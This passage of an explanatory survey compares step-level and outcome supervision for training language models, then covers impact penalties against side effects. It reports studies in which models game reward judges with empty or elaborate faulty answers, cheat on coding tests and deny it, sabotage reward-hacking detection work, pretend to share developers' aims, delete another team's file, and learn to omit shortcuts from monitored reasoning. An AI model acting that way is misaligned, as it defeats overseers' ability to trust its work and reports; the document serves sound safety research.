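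This is surprising because errors in the fitted step rewards might cancel in the log but not under a new policy. For example, the fitted reward could overrate early steps and underrate late ones by the same amount. But if the log contains many routes into a state and many routes out of it, in all combinations, the totals fit only if every route in has the same error and every route out has the opposite error. The error then depends only on the state in the middle, so it is potential shaping, which also cancels under any new policy the log covers.

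The fitted reward can therefore predict returns well and still be wrong about individual steps, so the theorem isn't enough for a developer who wants to know whether a step is valid. The theorem also treats step rewards and totals as two measurements of the same thing, but human step labels can include information that the result lacks. In the 16/64 example, the total is a perfect 1, so fitting a reward to it won't penalise the solution for crossing out the 6s.

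The theorem has other limits. It covers the number of trajectories but not computing time, so searching the list of rewards could take too long to be practical. It assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards and that the true reward is on the list. It also assumes a fixed log, so it doesn't cover an agent that has to explore.

For language models, C may not stay low either. If each token is an action, the state is all the text so far. The equivalent on the production line would be to record every earlier choice of tool, which would raise C from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss training on preferences between answers. Their theorem is therefore most reassuring for tasks such as robotics, where many histories lead to the same state, and least reassuring for long written reasoning.

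### Exploration and long chains

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has to gather its own data. Three of its four authors also proved the earlier theorem about logged data. The paper gives an algorithm that learns from totals in a reasonable number of attempts, as long as some single set of data could cover all the policies under consideration.

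They also construct a task where outcome supervision fails badly, even though the task has only two steps and the agent knows exactly what its actions do. The unknown reward depends on d features of the situation. If the agent sees a reward after each step, the number of attempts it needs grows roughly as d², so doubling d roughly quadruples that number. If it sees only the total reward, the number grows exponentially, so doubling d roughly squares it.

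Fitting a step reward first and exploring afterwards, the natural way to use the earlier theorem, can also fail because the fitted reward may keep leading the agent back to places where it learns nothing new. In the worst case, the agent never finds a good policy. Chen and colleagues avoid this by fitting the rewards and the values together.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that in long chains each step weakens the signal left by an earlier mistake, so the final result carries less information about steps further back. If a fraction η of the signal survives each step, ηᵏ remains after k steps.

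One of Emadi's examples is a chip factory with 50 stages that tests 10,000 finished wafers. If 85% of the signal survives each stage, the final test can reveal faults in only about the last 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one earlier inspection. If 90% survives, the test can reach back 72 stages, which is enough to cover the whole factory. More data extends this reach slowly. At 85%, ten times as many wafers would add only about 14 stages. Generating more solutions from the same starting point also has limits, because their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of them gives no more information than ten independent ones.

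Emadi notes that coverage in this setting gets exponentially worse with length, so Jia and colleagues' theorem does not apply. The fading signal is still a smaller problem than it seems, because correcting a mistake at step 3 hardly improves the final result if the mistake hardly affected it. The exception is when the later steps are bad because the model hasn't learned them yet. A good opening may then look worthless until the model learns to complete the later steps, and a step label could keep the model from losing that opening in the meantime.

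How the algorithm combines step labels also matters. Suppose one policy gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time. It averages 99 correct steps, but only 37% of its solutions have no mistakes. Another policy writes a flawless solution half the time and makes four mistakes the other half, so it averages 98 correct steps. Adding up step scores favours the first policy, even though the second is better for a proof, where one mistake invalidates the whole argument. Lightman and colleagues multiply the steps' probabilities of being correct, which suits that kind of task because it estimates the chance that the whole solution is correct.

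### A claimed advantage that grows with length

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims to have settled how many examples step labels save. According to the thesis, a learner given only final answers needs about H/ln H times as many examples to reach the same accuracy as one given step labels, where H is again the number of steps (n in the thesis). That would be 6.7 times as many examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100.

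Even if taken at face value, the claim doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues' theorem, which is about finding a good policy from logged trajectories with good coverage. Guo's learner has to produce a *verifier*, which decides whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. Guo also assumes that different models can reach the same answers equally often through different intermediate steps. The advantage disappears without that assumption, according to the thesis. Jia and colleagues also show only that the two kinds of supervision are equivalent up to powers of H. Their bound on the number of trajectories contains H³, which is 8,000 for 20 steps, so their result easily allows a sevenfold difference.

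The printed proof doesn't establish the factor. With T training examples and H steps, the thesis gives an upper bound on the verifier's error proportional to H ln(T/H)/T with step labels, and states a lower bound proportional to H ln(T)/T with final answers. For 20 steps and 10,000 examples, and with the same constant in front, these differ by a factor of about 1.5 rather than 6.7. The longer proof in the appendix doesn't establish the larger factor either, since the sample sizes it derives are slightly larger for step labels than for final answers.

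The H/ln H rule is better treated as a conjecture supported by one measurement. On MATH problems, where solutions averaged 14.3 steps, Guo found that final answers required 4.8 times as many examples as step labels. The rule predicts a ratio of 5.4, or 4.1 after an adjustment for labelling errors. A reduction that large would be useful, but a measurement at one average solution length can't show that the reduction grows with length.

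A firmer result about length concerns learning from demonstrations. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of simple text generators, the number of examples a learner needs doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning if the learner sees every token of it. This fits the version of the 2022 experiment that imitated human solutions, but it doesn't apply directly to grading a model's own attempts.

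### A step judge that never saw a step label

By September 2026, the kind of label seemed to matter less than what the judge does with it. Fan and colleagues compared their judge, which had learned only from verdicts on whole solutions, with judges that had learned from step labels:

| Judge | What it learned from | Score for finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Their method, 4 billion parameters, "thinking" model | Outcomes | 85.2 |
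| Their method, 4 billion, ordinary model | Outcomes | 77.7 |
| SCAN, same ordinary model | Estimated step labels | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion | Estimated and AI-written step labels | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Lightman and colleagues' human step labels | 56.5 |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they start from the same model. The estimated labels in the third row depend on whether a model can still reach the right answer after a given step, so a wrong step can be labeled correct if a later step happens to repair it.

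Even this pair differs in more than its labels, because Fan and colleagues' judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and SCAN does not. The written reasoning appears to be essential. An early round of training raised the judge's step score by 13.9 points when it reasoned first, but by only 0.7 points when it gave labels without reasoning. Two older methods that also learn from outcomes, but without written reasoning, scored 41.5 and 45.3 even with 197,000 solutions. These results support Jia and colleagues' suspicion that outcome supervision has often lost because of weak algorithms, not missing information.

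The method doesn't always work. With one weaker starting model, the verdicts on whole solutions improved quickly, but the step score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues think the model had learned a shortcut for guessing whether a solution was wrong.

Being better at finding mistakes also did little to help a judge choose solutions. Training raised the best judge's score at finding the first mistake by 25 points, but its accuracy at picking one of eight solutions rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems. Voting reached 67.8%, and a perfect judge would have reached 78.1%, so there was room to improve. Neither test measures how well the judge would teach another model.

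### A fair trial

The missing experiment is to train the same model in several ways, each with the same budget of labelling time and computing. One copy would learn from final results, another from human step labels, and a third from a judge like Fan and colleagues', which needs no step labels. The researchers would then test single answers, since selecting among several could hide the differences, and ask independent raters to check the reasoning.

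They should repeat this with tasks of different lengths. If the H/ln H rule is right, step labels should cut the number of examples by a factor of about 4 for 10 steps, 11 for 40 and 32 for 160. If the factor doesn't grow with task length, or falls to 1 once the outcome-trained copies use better algorithms, then paying people to label steps mostly compensates for poor training algorithms.

The trial should also include work without an answer key, such as legal briefs or research plans. When math problems have known answers, easy grading gives outcome supervision a large advantage, and it may well produce better final answers but worse reasoning. Grading a legal brief requires someone to read the whole document, so marking the first bad argument adds little work. If step labels don't teach better there, they are unlikely to do so elsewhere.

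## What happens when training pushes hard against the judge?

A judge that marks legal briefs well at the start of training may do badly later, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. If one answer in a group of eight exploits one of these mistakes and the rest score 0, GRPO gives every token in that answer an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a lone correct answer. Answers that exploit a rare mistake can therefore become the model's usual output.

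Supporters of process supervision say that a step judge is harder to fool, because a bad method has to get past it at every step. Critics say that it is easier to fool, because it is a learned model, while a fixed rule can often check a final answer. The two sides are talking about different choices, and all four combinations exist:

| | Fixed rule | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the result | Comparing an answer with the key, running tests on code | A language model that grades answers |
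| Scores the steps | A proof checker | A process reward model |

Experiments on reward gaming tend to compare a process reward model with an answer key. The two differ both in whether they are learned and in whether they judge the steps or the final answer, so the experiments can't show which difference matters.

### Shortcuts that can't supply the steps

An outcome reward gives a sound method and a shortcut the same score if they produce the same results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for coins.

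*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that outcome training favours a shortcut if it is easier to learn than the real method and predicts the reward equally well. If the shortcut works on a share η of new problems and has an average error of at least δ on the others, the overall error is at least (1 − η)δ, however much more data of the same kind the model trains on. For example, a shortcut that is right on 90% of new problems and wrong on the rest has an error rate of 10%. The paper argues that the shortcut fails with a step judge, because it jumps to the answer and can't supply valid steps.

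The test used 472 maths problems, each in an ordinary version and a version with a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20, but a model that follows the usual order of operations will answer 14.

| Model | Outcome training: ordinary rules | Outcome training: changed rules | Step training: ordinary rules | Step training: changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
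| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 68.0% | 38.1% | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 79.2% | 43.6% | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 46.4% | 22.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |

A standard test would not have shown most of the difference, because the two kinds of training gave similar accuracy under ordinary rules. The models trained on outcomes often restated the new rule correctly but then calculated in the old order.

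This suggests that step training can teach a more flexible method, but it doesn't show how long a step judge stays accurate when a model trains on its scores. The theory assumes a judge that rejects shortcuts, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues admit that such a judge is expensive and difficult to build. They extend the argument to flawed judges, but only if the judge catches the shortcuts the model uses. Training is likely to break that condition, because it rewards the model for every shortcut the judge misses.

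### Near-perfect scores and almost no right answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME. Its only reward was the score from a process reward model. The researchers also checked its final answers but didn't use those checks in training.

They did this with two judges. The Skywork judge estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the reward was its estimate at the last step. The Qwen judge looks for wrong steps, and the reward was its lowest score for any step.

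| Judge | Score from the judge | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Reached 1.0 within 100 training steps | Fell to 0% |

The paper's headline result, scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combines the two runs.

With the Skywork judge, the model learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions. To measure how much of the gain in score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. So 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395) depended on the wording. The rest remained after rephrasing, but that doesn't mean the solutions were correct.

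With the Qwen judge, the model ended up writing a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so a judge that checks only for errors gives it full marks.

Before training, style had seemed to have little effect on either judge's scores. Rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the average score by 0.02 or less for both the Qwen judge and a larger version of the Skywork judge. An unfounded assumption in the reasoning lowered the Qwen judge's average score by 0.78, but the larger Skywork judge's by only 0.15.

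The training experiment used one small model and very hard problems. An accuracy of 3–4% on the 2024 AIME amounts to about one of its 30 problems. A model that can hardly ever solve a problem gains little from trying, so fooling the judge is almost the only way to raise its score. An answer key would have been harder to fool, but it would also have taught the model very little, because at 3% accuracy all eight solutions in a group fail 78% of the time. The study shows that step judges can fail completely, but a more capable model might have learned some mathematics first.

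### A step judge trained without labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used easier problems and mostly stronger models. They built two step judges from the same language model and trained both on solutions from the collection that Lightman and colleagues had labelled. One judge learned from the human labels. The other learned without them, from the original language model's ratings of how plausible each guess about the first wrong step was. The model produced these ratings while processing about 13 solutions together.

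They then trained three models on the harder problems in MATH, for up to 532 rounds, with each judge's scores as the reward.

| Model in training | Judge with human labels | Judge without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred rounds | No gaming seen |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed within 50 rounds | No gaming seen |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed after about 30 rounds | Gaming after about 100 rounds |

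After a collapse, the models wrote empty or nearly empty answers, which the judge trained on human labels scored at about 0.65. The one model that gamed the other judge wrote a correct opening step and then stopped, and the published examples of these answers scored between 0.94 and 0.99.

Stopping early raised the reward because the reward was roughly the lowest score of any step. A complete solution with nine steps that score 0.98 and one that scores 0.8 would get about 0.8, while its opening step alone would get 0.98. The same logic explains why the Qwen judge scored an empty promise highly. Rewarding progress instead of correctness would remove this incentive, but only if the progress estimates are accurate. The small model also exploited the Skywork judge, which estimates the chance of success.

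To find out why the judge without labels lasted longer, Gadetsky and colleagues had it label the solutions and trained a third judge on those labels by the ordinary method. The empty answers did not come back, although the model now put its whole solution into a single step. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from the pattern of the labels rather than the training procedure. They have not worked out why training on the human labels leads a judge to give empty answers high scores.

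Gadetsky and colleagues also checked the final answer against the key for 10% of the data, a test that an empty answer can't pass. This didn't reliably delay the gaming, and in one case the collapse came earlier. They suggest that a larger share or a different weighting might work better.

The step judges still improved training before they failed. The smallest model's average accuracy on three sets of maths problems was 43.2% after training on the answer key alone and 47.3% with the judge without labels. With the judge that had human labels, it was 45.8% at the last checkpoint before the collapse. A developer who stops training in time can benefit from a judge that would eventually fail. Here, a sudden drop in answer length revealed the collapse. Elaborate nonsense of the kind the Skywork judge rewarded would be harder to notice without an answer key.

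### Tests that report a false success

Fixed rules are most reliable when the model can't interfere with what they measure, as when a maths answer is checked against a key. But the tests for a program often run on the same computer as the program, so a coding agent may be able to make them report success without solving the problem.

Anthropic studied what this does to a model in *From shortcuts to sabotage* (November 2025). Its researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in environments from the company's real production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. At the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained, such as pretending to share its developers' aims. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

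Further training on human preferences improved the model's behaviour in chats, but the problem persisted in some agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour didn't appear. Anthropic began using the technique to train Claude. The faulty tests rewarded cheating with or without this instruction, so the other misbehaviour depended on what the instructions implied about cheating as well as on the reward.

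Later experiments have given mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used coding environments with similar weaknesses outside a company's production training and found some misalignment. It left out problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try, which makes honest success rarer and cheating relatively more rewarding, as the hard AIME problems did. Other models have learned to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned, possibly because earlier safety training had taught them to treat cheating on a test as separate from malice.

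It is also hard to tell from ordinary behaviour what a model has learned to pursue. As long as the grader is right, a model that aims for a high grade acts just like one that aims to do the task. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, try to distinguish the two by giving models contrasting beliefs about what a grader rewards. If a model's behaviour changes to match the belief, it is probably seeking the reward.

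Gaming was still common in 2026, though more so in some models than in others. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes results that the safety company Gray Swan published in December from 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using.

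The wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce gaming. But these tests don't reveal which rewards the companies used, so we can't tell from them whether the differences came from judging results or judging steps. They also cover only the kinds of cheating testers thought to look for.

### What a penalty on written reasoning teaches

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that cheats often describes its plan there, and a monitor that reads the plan catches more cheating than one that has only the finished work. Developers may be tempted to also penalise the model for what it wrote.

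Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average. A new penalty subtracts 1 whenever the written reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| Behaviour | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With the penalty, training favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it. If a monitor reads the reasoning but doesn't affect the reward, the model gains nothing by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning. The developers can then find and fix the faulty test, after which the shortcut earns no reward whether or not the model mentions it.

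*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

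Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same period, features that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start of training, it took 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted hacking-related terms would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts. A monitor reading the reasoning could still have caught most of them, because the model still mentioned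 most of them.

Google also did a similar run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The size of the effect may differ between models. Cheng reports that Gemini models control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's models do, which could make it easier for Gemini models to learn to leave things out.

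A model's reasoning can be incomplete even when the reward doesn't judge it. At the start of Google's run, the model already failed to mention about one shortcut in nine. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which researchers trained models on questions with planted hints that pointed to a wrong answer and rewarded the models for giving that answer. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

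### Reasoning that people endorse

These results complicate OpenAI's 2023 claim that process supervision directly trains a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans". OpenAI also expected the reasoning to be easier to interpret, since the model would be following a process that people had approved.

The claim can be true and still give little assurance. People would probably have endorsed more of the reasoning at the end of Google's run, because it contained far fewer mentions of hacking. Rewarding reasoning that looks right doesn't guarantee that the reasoning describes how the model reached its answer.

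Penalising a false calculation is less likely to make a model hide its reasoning than penalising an admission that it is taking a shortcut. OpenAI's labellers marked steps in mathematical solutions, and a model usually needs those steps to solve a hard problem. If it leaves one out, it is more likely to get the answer wrong. But it can leave out a remark such as "these tests check only one case" and still take the shortcut. This difference may matter less if future models can do more of the work without writing it down.

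People who favour training on steps reply that the reward can depend on only part of the text. The model works out each step in a private scratchpad and then presents it, and the step judge scores only what is presented. A separate monitor reads the scratchpad for signs that the model is trying to fool the judge, but its findings don't affect the reward. If training also optimises each step separately, as in *MONA*, it doesn't reward the model for setting up tricks that work only in later steps.

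Google's comparison run gives this proposal some support, since mentions of hacking held steady once the penalty no longer applied to them. The separation may not be perfect, because the same network writes both texts. If training teaches it to leave awkward facts out of the presented steps, it may start leaving them out of the scratchpad too. Developers also have to keep the monitor's findings out of training altogether. Even without a penalty, discarding every solution the monitor flags would favour a model that cheats without mentioning it.

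## Does the choice prevent unwanted side effects?

An agent that doesn't cheat can still do a lot of damage if its reward leaves out most of what people care about. A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that its task doesn't require. The delivery robot breaks the vase because the short route's return is 0.171 higher, and a reward for reaching the shelf is the same whether or not the vase breaks.

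A rule against all irreversible changes would be too strict, since a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette. A list of forbidden changes would probably be incomplete.

Even a correct entry on the list can cause trouble. Suppose a state reward gives 1 for arriving at the shelf and subtracts 2 for every step that ends with the vase broken. The cat is about to knock the vase over. The robot can go around the hall as usual or first spend a step shutting the cat in a cupboard.

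| What the robot does | Return |
|---|---|
| Leaves the cat alone | −2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.729 = −6.149 |
| Shuts the cat in a cupboard first | 0.9⁴ = 0.656 |

The robot shuts the cat in, and it would also restrain an owner who wanted to throw the vase away. A transition reward that subtracts 2 only once, when the vase breaks, has the same fault, because leaving the cat alone then returns −1.271. An action reward could penalise only the robot's own walk through the hall, but it would still penalise that walk after somebody moved the vase.

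A reward that penalizes the robot only for its own effects has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The new state shows a broken vase and the action shows the robot going round the hall, but neither shows what the cat would have done if the robot had stood still. Predicting that requires a model of how the world behaves.

Many proposals therefore subtract an *impact penalty* from the task reward:

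r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s′ is the *baseline* state used for comparison, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A suitable β makes the penalty larger than the small gain from the short route but smaller than the large reward for an omelette.

### Counting the states that remain within reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed a measure called relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. The reachability of state y from state x is

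R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps from x to y. If γ is 1, this is simply the best chance of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states s:

d = average over s of max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Suppose the robot can stand in ten places and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes 20 states. With γ = 1 and a whole vase, the robot can reach all 20. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only ten, so d = 0.5. If the penalty applies once, the short route returns 0.9 − 0.5β and the long one 0.729, so the robot takes the long route whenever β is above 0.342. If the cat breaks the vase regardless of what the robot does, the baseline also contains a broken vase, so the penalty is zero.

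An older approach penalizes the agent only for losing the ability to return to the baseline, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability gives only a slightly larger penalty for breaking a hundred. Breaking the first vase puts half of all states out of reach, the second another quarter and the tenth less than a thousandth, so a robot that has broken nine vases has little reason to avoid breaking the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, and learning those weights from human feedback.

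### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability compares every state with every other, which is impractical in a large world. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, instead uses a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, the agent learns a Q-function Qᵢ. In a later version, the reward is

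R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

The original version also divides the penalty by the total value of doing nothing, so that the scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter.

Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and reaching a battery charger.

| Auxiliary goal | Value if the robot waits | Value if it enters the hall | Value if it sets off round the hall |
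|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers in the vase | 0.8 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Reaching the charger | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Average change from waiting | – | 0.45 | 0.05 |

If we ignore the penalties on later steps, the short route returns 0.9 − 0.45λ and the long one returns 0.729 − 0.05λ. The robot takes the long route if λ is between about 0.43 and 14.6. Above that, it doesn't leave the door at all.

The penalty also counts the improved access to the charger. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes more able to pursue most goals, so penalising only losses would not discourage this. But the penalty can also discourage welcome improvements.

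According to Turner and colleagues, random goals help to protect a vase because abilities tend to rise and fall together, so an agent that remains able to do many arbitrary things probably also remains able to do what people want. However, the penalty measures the robot's abilities, not its owner's. On the podcast AXRP, Turner said this was largely because a robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's.

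### What to compare with

The baseline determines what an agent counts as its own doing. Each of the common choices has a characteristic fault.

| Baseline | The robot compares the present with | What the penalty depends on | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as the robot found it | The current state | Stops changes that others cause |
| Inaction | The world if the robot had never acted | The current state and the time elapsed | Undoes its own good work |
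| Stepwise inaction | The world if the robot had skipped its last action | The states before and after that action | Ignores damage it has already set in motion |

The first fault is *interference*. Krakovna and colleagues tested for it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal just as fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. When the baseline was the starting state, agents trained with relative reachability or the AUP measure took the dish, because many states become unreachable once the customer has eaten the sushi. With either inaction baseline, they left it on the belt.

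Undoing good work is called *offsetting*. In another test, the belt carried a vase that would break at the end, and the agent got a reward of 50 for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, agents trained with several versions of the penalty took the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if they had done nothing, so they were penalized for as long as it stayed whole. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, gives the example of a system that cures cancer and then kills as many people as the cancer would have killed.

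The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting because the agent is penalized only once for each action. To catch delayed effects, the algorithm simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing afterward. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, for instance, it is penalized before the vase lands.

But this doesn't give the agent a reason to prevent damage it has already set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. Unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. On the next step the broken vase is already the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. In the AXRP interview, Turner said he didn't know how to keep the advantages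 of the stepwise baseline without this problem.

Closing the door is a kind of offsetting, so the agent should undo some of its effects but not others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest returning to the inaction baseline and defining the *task* reward over states. If the agent gets 1 for every step on which the vase is off the belt, instead of a single reward for removing it, it loses all the later rewards by putting the vase back. In the door example, the task reward doesn't depend on whether the door is open, so the agent is free to close it. This is an advantage of state rewards, but the designer must correctly specify which effects are part of the task.

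Inaction can also be a poor baseline. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills anyway, so a penalty that compares outcomes with those of inaction wouldn't discourage an agent driving the car from spilling the coffee.

### Results in small worlds

Turner and colleagues compared these designs in five gridworlds, each with one opportunity for a side effect or a perverse response to the penalty.

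| Agent | Doesn't wedge a crate in a corner | Doesn't bump into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Doesn't put a rescued vase back | Doesn't block a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
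| AUP, penalty for losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Full AUP, stepwise baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The full version used 30 random auxiliary goals, though five were enough in the crate test. It also had a perfect model of the world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error without a model failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalised gains, so the table is stronger evidence about baselines than about which measure is better.

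Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method rewards an agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, but only those that would have been possible if it had done nothing. In their test puzzle, an agent collects two coins and can push two boxes into places where they get stuck for good. An agent with no penalty got both boxes stuck. An agent rewarded for being able to return to the starting state did too, because picking up the first coin had already made returning impossible. An agent trained with the new method got neither box stuck. When a neural network estimated the future rewards, as larger worlds require, the agent got an average of 0.53 boxes stuck, and 1.04 out of three in a bigger puzzle.

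### A world with billions of states

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a much harder test, *SafeLife*. It's based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so one move can start a long chain of changes. The agent gets points for building or removing certain patterns but none for preserving the fragile green patterns nearby. Some levels contain "spawners", which keep producing new yellow cells at random.

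Wainwright and Eckersley measured side effects by comparing each level at the end with the same level left to develop by itself. During training, they used only a simple penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state. These are the results for removing patterns, with all scores as a share of the maximum:

| Level | Penalty per changed cell | Task score | Damage to green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
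|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| No spawners | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| No spawners | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – |
| Spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |

Without spawners, the penalty reduced damage but made agents somewhat worse at the task. With spawners, it made agents destroy new yellow cells to keep the level as it was at the start, which is the sushi problem on a larger scale. The 0.09 is within random variation. On levels where the agent only had to find the exit, even a penalty of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% and did not protect the green patterns.

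In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP on SafeLife. They used only one auxiliary goal, which came from a small network trained to compress game images into a single number.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy | 28% | higher |
| Removing patterns, easy | about 75% | about the same |
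| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

The reduction in side effects with spawners is impressive, since agents penalized for changing cells usually earned no reward on that task. On the other three tasks, those agents earned less reward than AUP agents but did less damage on two. Both methods did well on the easy building task. The agents were tested on the levels they had trained on, but in a separate experiment with a new level in every episode, there were still fewer side effects than with no penalty. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one.

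Turner has since become less hopeful about impact penalties for very capable systems. In the AXRP interview, he imagined a knob that sets how much impact an AI may have. Competition would push companies to turn it up, and it would take only one of them to turn it too far.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

States may contain more information about people's wishes than the designers of impact penalties assume. A vase that has stood in a busy hall for years is probably intact because people took care not to break it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turn this into a learning method in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. The robot looks at the state s₀ in which it starts work and considers how a person, Alice, might have produced it:

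P(s₀ | θ) = sum over possible pasts ending in s₀ of P(past | θ)

The numbers θ are the weights in Alice's reward, such as the weight on broken vases. The method assumes that Alice is noisily rational. Starting from a mild preference for small weights, it looks for the weights that best explain s₀. It then adds the inferred reward to the one the designer specified.

Suppose Alice has crossed the hall ten times. Each crossing had a 30% chance of breaking the vase if she didn't care about it, and a 1% chance if she did. The chance that the vase is still whole is 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028 in the first case and 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 in the second. A robot that began with even odds and finds the vase whole should be 97% sure that she cares. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of such a room as an implicit human choice, so robots can learn from it as they do from comparisons or demonstrations.

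Shah and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds:

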